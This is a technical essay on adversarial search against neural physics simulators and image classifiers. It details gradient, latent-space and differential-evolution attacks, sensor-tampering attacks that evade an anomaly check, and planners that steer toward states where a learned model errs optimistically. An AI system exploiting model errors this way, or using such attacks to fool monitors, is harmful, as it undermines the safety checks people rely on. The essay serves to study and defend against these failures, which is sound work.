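# Constraining adversarial search to physically realizable inputs for learned simulators

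## Learned simulators, adversarial search, and which states count

A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict either a physical system's next state or the whole field of pressures, temperatures or velocities that solves the governing equations. Engineers also call it a surrogate because it stands in for something slower, either a numerical method they trust or the physical system itself. The reference solver is whichever of these serves as the standard of correctness. Adversarial search optimizes over inputs to make the network disagree with the reference solver as much as possible. Without restrictions, it tends to return inputs that no physical system could produce. Researchers therefore restrict the search to plausible inputs, which risks excluding failures that a real machine would encounter.

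Learned simulators are attractive because they are fast. FourCastNet, a weather network, produces a week-long global forecast in under two seconds (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, 2024). NNfoil-C, a network for air flow over wings, covers every shape and flight condition in its range after one training run of 18.8 hours, whereas a conventional solver handles one case at a time.

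### Approving a policy on a simulator's predictions

Researchers can use fast learned simulators to test robot policies, the programs that pick a robot's actions. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a video model that predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see, given the poses the robot is about to take. The team ran eight versions of the robot's policy in this model, and more than 1,600 trials on real robots confirmed that it ranked policies well. They also used the model to search for unsafe behavior. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand, and the real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. But objects sometimes appeared in the video from nowhere, and contact with small objects remained hard to simulate.

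A learned simulator can rank policies well and still make errors that matter. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models, which predict the consequences of actions, and found that agreement on how often policies succeed did not ensure agreement on how they fail. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated robot arm relies on a safety filter that overrides the policy when the model predicts trouble. Ordinary training errors were enough to misplace the filter's boundary between safe and unsafe states. Average accuracy is also a poor guide once something optimizes against the model. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

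The most ambitious version of this practice would replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification "relative to the world model". It ranks world models from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and places a trained black-box simulator at Level 1. It also warns that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations.

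According to one of their footnotes, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The bound on ε has to hold at the states the policy visits. An error rate measured on a test set does not establish this, because the policy's actions affect which states it reaches, and those may differ from the states in the test set.

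To the objection that no world model will ever be accurate enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on some assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That seems right for a model that people wrote down. It is weaker for a neural network, whose assumptions sit in its training data. (Having a language model write the world model as code gives something people can read, though not necessarily something true: in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 such models of games passed mechanical checks and 28 matched the reference exactly.)

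Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59m programme to build tools for this kind of verification. The programme has since changed course, which Dalrymple, then its director, attributed to AI capabilities advancing faster than expected in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) starts with cybersecurity but keeps the longer-term aim of certifying physical systems controlled by neural networks. It also includes monitors that check at run time whether observations still fit the model. ARIA is putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned second call for applications that join software to physical equipment, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Work on physical systems, where learned simulators would matter most, is therefore moving more slowly than the 2024 paper might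 suggest.

### True error, and how to climb it

Write F for the learned simulator, G for the reference solver and x for an input, such as the initial state of a fluid. The true error at x is ||F(x) − G(x)||, the size of the difference between the two outputs. Adversarial search looks for

max ||F(x) − G(x)|| over all x in S,

where S is the set of inputs the searcher allows.

Both terms change with x, which separates simulators from the image classifiers on which researchers first developed such attacks. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the attacker can hold the right answer fixed, but a slightly altered initial flow has a different future. Zhang and colleagues handled this properly for methane by moving the atoms by about 1% and rerunning the quantum-chemistry solver at the new positions before evaluating the network. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and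 Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) makes recomputing the right answer a general requirement. An attack that compares F at the new input with G at the old one would register an error even for a perfect simulator. Meeting this requirement takes a new solver run for every altered input, which *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) avoids with an attack that needs no solver.

The standard way to search is projected gradient ascent:

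1. Start from an input in S, often an ordinary test case.
2. Compute F(x) and G(x), then the direction in input space along which the error grows fastest. For half the squared error this is (J_F − J_G)ᵀ(F(x) − G(x)), where J_F and J_G are the matrices of partial derivatives of the simulator and the solver.
3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. If the step has left S, move to the nearest point of S. When S is a ball of radius ε around the starting input, this means shrinking the total change back to length ε.
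5. Repeat, typically 50 or 100 times.

The method searches locally, so failing to find an input with a large error does not prove that none exists. The results also depend heavily on the objective it maximizes. Sun attacked a network for Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow, from 50 starting inputs. At the largest budget, the mean true error reached 0.73 when the solver recomputed the correct answer during the attack, and 0.09 when the attack used the original answer throughout. On one input for the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern real fluids, the error rose from 34.82 to 263.9.

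In both fluid problems, the changes that did this damage were visibly more wrinkled than those from the weaker attacks. The only limit on S was the size of the change, so the search did not check whether such wrinkles could occur in a real fluid.

### What a failure means depends on S

If S is a small ball around a test case, a failure found in S shows that the simulator is fragile near that case. If S instead contains every array the network accepts, the search may find a failure at an array for which the reference solver has no physical answer. Such a failure is evidence about the network as a function, but perhaps not about anything else.

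In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) limited S to starting conditions and opening actions that the environment can execute, so that any failure they found could really happen. One test used PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, with 12,016 valid inputs and 64 queries per run. Their method found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random sampling. They then repeated selected cases with fresh random seeds to rule out flukes. They state that "Validity does not imply prevalence," and the results do not show how often these failures would occur in use.

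For a safety case, though, rarity is only partly reassuring. A state that random use would almost never produce can be the very state that a goal-directed program steers towards. So it matters whether S contains the states that such a program can get to, and for that it helps to keep four sets apart:

- Representable states are all the arrays the simulator accepts as input, physical or not.
- Realizable states are those the system could occupy under its laws.
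- Reachable states are the realizable ones that some available sequence of actions leads to from a permitted start.
- The support of the training data is the region from which the simulator's examples came.

The first three are nested, since every reachable state is realizable and every realizable state is representable. Fluid simulators illustrate the difference between realizable and representable states. *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds* (2026) treats a reference solver's states as points on a constraint set inside a larger space. A network that repeatedly takes its own output as input (a rollout) can drift off that set even without an adversary.

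Which states are reachable depends on the controller and the time allowed as well as on physics. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compute the reachable states of an emergency braking system. They start from the permitted starting states, work out every state that could follow under the controller and the allowed disturbances, and repeat from there. A small learned model supplies the images that the controller acts on, so the guarantee holds for the real car only as far as that model is faithful.

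The support of the training data, by contrast, depends on who collected them and which controller was used. A new policy, or more time under the old one, enlarges the reachable set without changing the data. A plan can still reach states outside the support, where a learned simulator is least trustworthy.

### A pendulum on a one-metre rod

A pendulum is simple enough to illustrate all four sets. Take a 1 kg bob on a stiff, weightless 1 m rod, with the pivot at the origin and y pointing up. The simulator stores position and velocity as four numbers, (x, y, vx, vy). The rod requires x² + y² = 1. Because the rod's length never changes, the velocity must be at right angles to it, so x·vx + y·vy = 0. The states that satisfy both equations form a two-dimensional surface, and four numbers picked at random have zero chance of landing exactly on it, so most states the simulator can represent are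 physically impossible.

Suppose the training data come from a pendulum swinging steadily 10° to either side. The recorded heights run from −1 to about −0.985 m, so the data include no upright states, and the bob never moves faster than 0.55 m/s.

A weak motor can still get the bob there. A torque of 1 newton-metre can hold the bob still only within about 6° of the bottom. But if the motor always pushes in the direction of travel, each pass widens the swing, by about 12° at first and by more later. Without friction, the bob reaches the top in about ten passes. A planner, which searches for the actions the simulator scores best, can find this pumping motion if the task rewards height.

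| State (x, y, vx, vy) | Description | Realizable | Reachable within a minute | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | rod shrunk to 0.71 m | no | no | no |
| (0, −1, 100, 0) | at the bottom, moving at 100 m/s | yes | no | no |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | upright and still | yes | yes | no |
| (0, −1, 0.55, 0) | passing the bottom of a 10° swing | yes | yes | yes |

The upright state is the dangerous one. In small swings, the bob accelerates back towards the middle at about 9.8 times its sideways displacement. If the network has learned exactly that rule, then for a bob at rest 0.1 m to the right of the top, it predicts an acceleration of 0.98 m/s² to the left, back towards balance. A real bob accelerates at 0.98 m/s² to the right and falls. An inspector who trusted the simulator could approve a controller that does nothing at the top.

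An adversarial search constrained by the rod equations can find this failure, because the upright state satisfies them. A search constrained by a model of the data will miss it, because a bell curve fitted to the recorded heights puts the top of the circle about 370 standard deviations from the mean, making it about as unlikely as a state with a broken rod. But the rod equations are too permissive, since they also allow the bob to move at 100 m/s, although this motor could not push it past 60 m/s in a minute.

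### Kinds of restriction

Researchers have several ways of drawing S, and they often combine them. *StablePDENet* (2026), for instance, requires each altered input to be physically admissible and also limits the size of the change. The main kinds are:

- Range limits keep each input number between a minimum and a maximum, as *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) does with a plant's operating envelope.
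- Physical constraints demand that equations such as the rod's hold, often through constraint projection, which moves a candidate to the nearest input that satisfies them.
- Energy weights make a state count for less the more energy it would take to produce.
- A generative prior, meaning a model of which inputs are likely, confines the search to inputs that resemble the data, or weights it towards them.
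- Searches over control inputs choose the actions and leave the dynamics to produce the states.
- Replay runs a found failure on the true system afterwards and discards it as a spurious counterexample if it disappears.

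## Images whose true data manifold is known

A generative prior does no harm if the failures it excludes are all ones that no real system could produce. Researchers who attack image classifiers have tested that premise for longer than anyone working on simulators. They usually study adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but which the network misclassifies.

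Natural images occupy a thin, curved set, called the data manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. The off-manifold hypothesis, a popular explanation for adversarial examples, holds that training fits the network on this set, and that a small change to the pixels moves an image off it, where the network's answers are arbitrary. This is hard to check on photographs because nobody can write down their manifold, so between 2018 and 2022 several teams built datasets whose manifold they knew exactly. They found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but that networks also fail on some images that lie on it.

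### Searching through a generator

A generator, or decoder, is a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an input such as an image. An encoder does the reverse. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained such pairs as VAE-GANs, in which a third network pushes the decoder towards realistic output. Their search works like this:

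1. Encode the starting image x as z.
2. Add a change ζ to z, with no entry larger than a radius η (0.3 in their main experiments).
3. Decode z + ζ into a new image.
4. Score the image by the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is.
5. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the decoder to ζ, take a small step, clip ζ to the radius, and repeat up to 40 times.

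For a learned simulator, the score in step 4 would be the true error.

Every candidate in this search is something the decoder can produce. The alternative is to change the pixels directly and apply constraint projection afterwards, and the results can be very different. Suppose the pendulum bob hangs at the bottom of its circle, at (0, −1), and the simulator's error grows fastest straight upwards. An unrestricted attack moves the bob to (0, −0.9). The nearest point on the circle is (0, −1), so the projection undoes the attack completely. A search over the rod's angle cannot make that move in the first place, and spends its steps going round the circle. (Projecting after every small step also works better than projecting once at the end, since any sideways movement then adds up.)

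Recent attacks on images use both approaches. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) changes pixels and then pulls the result back towards the manifold, often by a crude method such as resizing the image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent code of a pretrained image model, which limits the changes to smooth, low-frequency ones. A code of k numbers can describe a surface of at most k dimensions, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats this limit as too restrictive. It widens the search to 2k dimensions by adding the difference between two generated images to the original. The sum is therefore no longer guaranteed to lie on the generator's surface.

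### Failures on an exact manifold

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a dataset with no images. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran a gradient search of up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point to its original radius after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and the correct answer could not change. The search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

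They also proved that some of this is unavoidable. If any classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million still gives only 0.23. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a tiny cap of errors comes near almost every point.

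A simpler network in the same paper is accurate on average but wrong in most directions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies perfectly only if every coefficient falls within a certain range. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. The estimated error rate was still about 10⁻²⁰, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out at a typical point. Random testing would almost never find a misclassified point, but a search along one bad direction finds one easily.

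The sphere is a poor model of a thin manifold, though. Its surface has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leads off it. When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions below 100, the same search found no errors.

Stutz and colleagues used a dataset closer to real images, FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A formula generates every image, so it serves as an exact decoder. They first attacked the pixels, then looked for the transformation of the letter that came closest to each attacked image. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They attribute this to training, which brings the loss close to zero all along the manifold, so that the direction of steepest increase points straight off the manifold. The argument does not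 depend on classification, and it should apply equally to a simulator if training has made its error nearly constant along the data manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then searched through the exact decoder and still found failures, though with much more difficulty. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold both fell, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. They conclude that failures on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, and training on these failures did improve test accuracy. For simulators, a search along the data manifold can find errors that more data would fix, but a simulator that passes it may be no less fragile off the manifold.

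Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, let the right answer change during the attack, which neither of the previous experiments did. Their Squiggles images each show a single curve on a grid of 60 by 60 pixels, and the network has to say whether the curve crosses itself. A formula with 1,200 random numbers draws the curve, and a geometry program checks 100 points along it for crossings, so they could recompute the true label after every change. The manifold is thin because those 100 points determine the image, which gives it at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600. They trained a standard image network on 66 million curves, and it scored 98.75% on new ones.

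They attacked the latent code at nine radii, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging radius, 0.075, cut accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger radii did less harm because a curve that moved further often became easier to judge. A pixel attack with a barely visible change cut accuracy to 12.86%. None of the nine latent radii did nearly as much damage, so it matters little here that latent and pixel distances have different units.

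The two attacks also found different kinds of failure. Kindermans and Staats measured an image's difficulty by estimating the smallest latent change that would alter its true label. This change tended to be smaller for failures on the manifold than for typical images, and many of those failures look ambiguous to people too. The pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves.

They then added random noise to the pixels during training, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This is probably the most direct evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis, since covering the neighbourhood of the manifold with training data removed most of the failures. Accuracy fell to 88.52% at twice the resolution, with the attack scaled to match, and they do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely to larger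 inputs.

### How far along an approximate manifold

For real photographs, the manifold has to come from a learned model. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. A small change roughly perpendicular to the manifold would then be enough to move any image into the wrong class.

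To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input). At each step of the attack, they kept only the part of the gradient along the manifold's local directions. This attack had to change the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as much as an unrestricted one, measured by the length of the final change in pixels.

| Dataset | Pixel dimensions n | Manifold dimensions k | Distance along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | √(n/k) |
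|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column shows what we would expect if the manifold were a random slice of pixel space. An attack limited to k random directions out of n keeps about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, so if the decision boundary is flat, the attack must travel √(n/k) times as far. The measured ratios are about that size, higher on CIFAR-10 and lower on the other two datasets. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how few directions the manifold has, so the gap is only weak evidence that networks are especially reliable along the manifold. The right angles in FONTS should be discounted for the same reason. With typeface and letter fixed, six numbers control each 784-pixel image, so even a random change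 would leave that surface at about 85°.

### The contrary result

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reported that attacks on the manifold succeed more often than attacks off it. They compared a search through a generator with a standard pixel attack, on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist pixel attacks. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so a lower number means a stronger attack. (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

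| Dataset | Ordinary network, pixel attack | Ordinary network, latent attack | Hardened network, pixel attack | Hardened network, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.31% | 0.34% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

The claim is broader than these numbers support. On ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger only on the two CIFAR datasets. On hardened networks it was stronger on every dataset, but those networks had been trained against the pixel attack. Likewise, a CIFAR-10 network trained against latent attacks kept only 3.21% accuracy under the pixel attack. Robustness to one search is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another, and a developer who hardens a simulator against failures from one restricted search should not expect much protection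 against failures outside that search.

Much of the remaining disagreement with Shamir and colleagues comes from how each team measured distance. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues limited the pixel attack to a change of 8/255 per pixel and the latent attack to a radius of 0.1, which they chose by looking at the quality of the decoded images. These limits are not necessarily equivalent, and a decoded image can be far from the original in pixel distance.

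Their second experiment avoids the problem. It allowed the same distance in pixel space to two attacks on CIFAR-10, one along the 500 directions in which the images vary most and one along the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy under the first and 22% under the second. Direction for direction, then, the network was somewhat more fragile where the data vary. That is compatible with the longer distances that Shamir and colleagues found, because their unrestricted attack had 24 to 49 times as many directions to choose from. (The 500 directions span a flat region that contains plenty of arrays no camera would record, so this is a rough stand-in for the manifold.)

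Generator quality is a second problem. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' generator blurred an image as soon as they perturbed its code. They report no accuracy for images encoded and decoded without an attack, so blur may account for part of the drop in accuracy to 3.41%. Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder also reconstructed images poorly. Its reconstructions differed from the original photographs by an average of 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the attacks moved the images by only 1.87 and 0.85. Those attacks started at the original photograph, so they ran parallel to the approximate manifold, possibly far from it.

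It is harder to say how much the labels contribute, because neither team recomputed them. Xiao and colleagues specified a class for their generator to draw and assumed that the resulting image belonged to it. In Shamir and colleagues' pictures, the attack along the manifold visibly turns planes into birds and sevens into nines. If some of those images really changed class, the network classified them correctly, and its true errors are even further from the original images. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, their search crossed true class boundaries even at a radius of 0.1, and training on the results made the classifier slightly worse.

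Rerunning the reference solver removes this doubt for a simulator, but a person usually has to judge photographs. *SCOOTER* (2025) describes how to have people evaluate images from unrestricted attacks, including attacks that search a generator's latent space.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines this picture. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and found that attacked images shift towards directions that clean images rarely use. This extends the evidence that adversarial examples leave the manifold to a much larger kind of model. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that leaving the manifold "can't be the full explanation", because Stutz and colleagues also found failures on it. Its explanation is that the set of inputs a network accepts as a given concept, such as a cat, has far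 too many dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another possible cause, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than it has neurons.

### What a generator adds and what it leaves out

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes the data manifold from the generator manifold, which is everything a generator can produce, and describes the two as only "hopefully similar". A generator can produce impossible inputs or fail to produce possible ones.

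The pendulum that swings 10° to either side shows both errors. The bob is at (−0.17, −0.985) and (0.17, −0.985) at the ends of its swing. A generator that averages these two records puts the bob at (0, −0.985), which would require the rod to be 1.5 cm shorter than it is. The generator also never produces the upright position, even though the motor can reach it.

Impossible inputs waste effort, but they can be detected. Stutz and colleagues' learned generators drew an irregular letter A that does not belong to the true manifold, and on a dataset of faces, most of their attacked images were not very realistic. A person can see these flaws in a picture, and a realizability check can detect impossible inputs in a physical system, for example by measuring the rod.

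Missing inputs are worse because the search results don't reveal them. If the generator cannot produce the dangerous states, the search returns small errors, as it would for a sound simulator. A generator can miss inputs because its latent code is too short or because it has memorized its training data. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), a generator of handwritten fours reproduced its training images when smoothed only slightly and produced other fours when smoothed more.

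Tightening the limits on a search to avoid impossible inputs can also exclude possible ones. On learned manifolds, Stutz and colleagues kept each of the ten latent numbers between −2 and 2, where the generator is most reliable. If the ten numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as the generator's training assumes, about 37% of the generator's samples have at least one number outside those limits.

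Even a perfect model of a dataset would exclude some physically realizable inputs, because the dataset itself leaves them out. FONTS never rotates a letter by more than 90°, so an upside-down A is off its manifold, although anyone can print one. Whoever built the dataset chose that limit, and a traffic generator trained on recorded driving is likewise limited by its dataset. For molecules, energy can serve as a prior, and its limits come from physics instead.

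A network does not always fail outside its training distribution. Kindermans and Staats tested a network trained on curves from one formula on curves from a second formula. It scored 98.72%, almost as high as on curves from the first. They could not have found this by searching only curves from the first formula.

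## A heat exchanger model attacked within sensor ranges

Range limits are the easiest way to restrict an adversarial search, because engineers usually know the range of every sensor. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* describes a search within such limits for failures in four networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger. On one network, changing three of the 102 inputs almost always shifted the prediction by more than 30%. The limits allow patterns of heating unlike any in the training data, though the researchers present these attacks as physically feasible. The score also doesn't measure the network's error against the true flow.

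### How the search works

The fluid runs through a rectangular channel with a heated wall. Each network receives the fluid's inlet velocity and temperature, and the heat flux (the power entering per square metre of wall) at 100 points along the channel. It predicts the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. The reference solver, a commercial fluid dynamics program called Fluent, takes 45–90 minutes per case on 16 processor cores, while the networks take about two milliseconds.

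All four models are neural operators, networks that turn one function, such as a heating profile, into another, such as a flow field. The researchers trained them on 1,236 solved cases, and the models' average errors on 310 new cases were between 1.3% and 1.5%. The models differ mainly in how they process the heat flux and build the output. S-DeepONet goes through the 100 heat flux values in order and updates a running summary, so the last few values can have a large effect. POD-DeepONet builds each output field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the output can be. MIMONet and NOMAD have neither feature.

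The attacker may change 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs, and can query the network but not look inside it. The search method, differential evolution, improves a population of candidate attacks:

1. Write each candidate as a list of pairs, each giving the number of an input and its new value. Start with 40 candidates for every input the attack may change, so 120 for three inputs.
2. Run the network on each candidate and score it by how far the prediction moves, as a fraction of the original prediction's size.
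3. For each candidate, build a challenger. Take the best candidate so far and add the difference between two others picked at random, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.
4. Round the challenger's input numbers to whole numbers and clip its new values to the permitted range.
5. Keep the challenger if it scores higher than the candidate it challenges. Repeat for up to 150 generations.

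As the candidates grow more alike, their differences shrink, so the search narrows without using a gradient.

Step 4 restricts each new value to within one standard deviation of its mean in the training data. The allowed ranges are 4.25–4.77 m/s for the inlet velocity, 275.4–309.4 K for the inlet temperature, and 6,285–18,891 W/m² for the heat flux at any point.

### How often it succeeded

The table shows how often the search moved a prediction by more than 30%. The last column gives the result for random changes within the same limits.

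| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 3 inputs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 1.9% |

The gap between 94.5% and 1.0% is partly due to how many candidates each method could try. The random baseline had 50 tries per case, whereas differential evolution can score about 18,000 candidates when it changes three inputs. S-DeepONet's weak spot is the last three heat flux points, which are just one of the 171,700 ways to choose three inputs out of 102, so 50 random tries would almost never pick them. The comparison still shows that a modest amount of random testing would miss the problem.

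Differential evolution also misses some successful attacks. In a separate comparison on NOMAD with ten changed inputs, a gradient search succeeded in 82% of cases and differential evolution in 66%. On S-DeepONet with three inputs, the gradient search succeeded in only 6%. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could do within these limits.

The researchers also tested whether routine monitoring would detect an attack, using a check that flags any output more than three standard deviations from the network's usual predictions. The check missed every successful single-input attack on all four networks, but it flagged every successful three-input attack on S-DeepONet. The most effective attacks are thus easy to detect, and the undetected ones crossed the 30% threshold in at most a quarter of cases.

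### Why a box of limits is not a joint constraint

The limits don't keep changed heat flux values within the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of training examples), contrary to the paper's claim that they do this for every changed value.

Every heating profile in the training data has the same shape, q_max · sin(πz/H), where z is the distance along the channel and H is the channel's length. Only the peak, q_max, varies, between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m², so it determines all 100 values in a profile. A weighted average of two profiles has the same shape, with a peak between theirs, so the convex hull of the training profiles is a line segment in a 100-dimensional space. Changing only one of the 100 values always moves a profile off that segment, even when the new value is well within range.

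The limits are also the same at every point, because the researchers calculated one mean and one standard deviation for the whole profile. If the 100 points are evenly spaced from end to end, the permitted and actual ranges compare as follows:

| Point on the channel | sin(πz/H) | Training data (W/m²) | Permitted by the search (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 8,000–20,000 | 6,285–18,891 |
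| One quarter along | 0.707 | 5,657–14,142 | 6,285–18,891 |
| Last but one | 0.032 | 254–635 | 6,285–18,891 |

At the last point but one, the lowest value the search may choose is ten times the highest value in the training data, and about 53 standard deviations above the average there. The real values near the ends lie outside the permitted range, so once the search selects one of those points, it has to raise the heat flux enormously. The attacks on S-DeepONet cluster at the last three points, where the change reaches about two standard deviations of the whole profile, or 12,600 W/m². (The limits themselves look odd. Peaks spread evenly between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m² give an average heat flux of about 8,900, but the paper reports 12,588. Limits based on the stated profile would run from about 4,000 to 13,900 W/m², which does not change the argument.)

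Separate limits for each point would remove the absurd values near the ends, but they would still allow combinations that never occur in the training data. For example, the data include a heat flux of 5,657 W/m² a quarter of the way along and 20,000 W/m² in the middle, but never together, because the first implies a peak of 8,000 W/m² and the second a peak of 20,000 W/m². Excluding such combinations requires a joint constraint, such as an equation relating the values at different points.

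The researchers make a similar mistake when they argue that anomaly detectors would miss the attacks. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is after allowing for correlations. Their bound adds at most 1 to the squared distance for each changed input, which would be right if the inputs were uncorrelated. But the 100 heat flux values rise and fall in exact proportion, so a detector that had learned those correlations should immediately flag a single value that is out of proportion.

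The altered profiles are off-manifold but may still be physically realizable, depending on the heater. The points are about a centimetre apart, and a wall with separately controlled heating strips could perhaps produce a hot spot that small.

Range limits suit the inlet velocity and temperature much better. The researchers appear to have drawn these independently of each other and of the peak heat flux, so any combination within their ranges is an ordinary operating condition. For these inputs, though, the limits are too strict, covering about half of each training range and only about three in ten combinations of the two. A planner controlling the pump could raise the inlet velocity to 5 m/s, which is within the training range, but the search could not.

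### What the score measures

The researchers consider an intruder who alters sensor readings on their way to the network while the heat exchanger runs as before. The true flow hasn't changed, and the network's original prediction is within about 1.5% of it, so the distance between the altered and original predictions is a good estimate of the error. People could tamper with the observations that feed a weather network in the same way. But Fluent would fail this test too, since it returns the wrong flow if someone gives it the wrong inlet velocity. The test shows how much error a false reading can cause, which is a reason to protect the sensors.

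A planner poses a different problem because it changes the actual inlet velocity, so a good simulator's prediction should change with the true flow.

Some of the reported failures look like correct predictions of this kind. All successful single-input attacks on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet, and 79% of those on S-DeepONet, changed the inlet velocity or temperature. The largest change in velocity that the limits allow is from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s, or 19%. Among the single-input attacks that passed the 30% threshold, the velocity component that carries most of the flow changed by 15–17% on average in all four networks. If those percentages refer to physical units, the real flow would probably change by about as much. Four differently built networks are also unlikely to make the same large mistake. (The pressure changed by 61–73%, which is harder to interpret, since a percentage change in pressure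 depends on where its zero is set.)

The attacks on the heat flux are more likely to expose real model errors than those on inlet conditions. About half of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet changed only the heat flux, and they moved the prediction by 43% on average. Raising the last three points by 12,600 W/m² each would add only about 4% to the total heat entering a typical channel. That seems unlikely to change the real flow by 43%, so most of the change in the prediction is probably error. However, these heat flux inputs look nothing like normal operation, whereas the attacks on inlet conditions are realizable but may not expose errors.

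The paper also proves that a sufficiently accurate network must share the sensitivities of the system it models, and concludes that accuracy itself makes the network vulnerable. That follows only if every large response counts as a failure, but the network should respond strongly where the real system does.

Rerunning Fluent on the finished attacks would settle most of this. Doing so for 310 cases would take roughly 230–465 hours on one 16-core machine, about a fifth of the computing time used to build the dataset.

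### Three ways to score an attack

Sun separates three objectives that an attack could maximize. F is again the learned simulator, G the reference solver, x the original input and δ the change:

- L1 = ||F(x + δ) − F(x)|| is how far the network's prediction moves.
- L2 = ||F(x + δ) − G(x)|| is the distance from the solver's answer at the original input.
- L3 = ||F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)|| is the distance from the solver's answer at the altered input, which is the true error.

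The heat exchanger attacks maximized L1, divided by the size of the original prediction.

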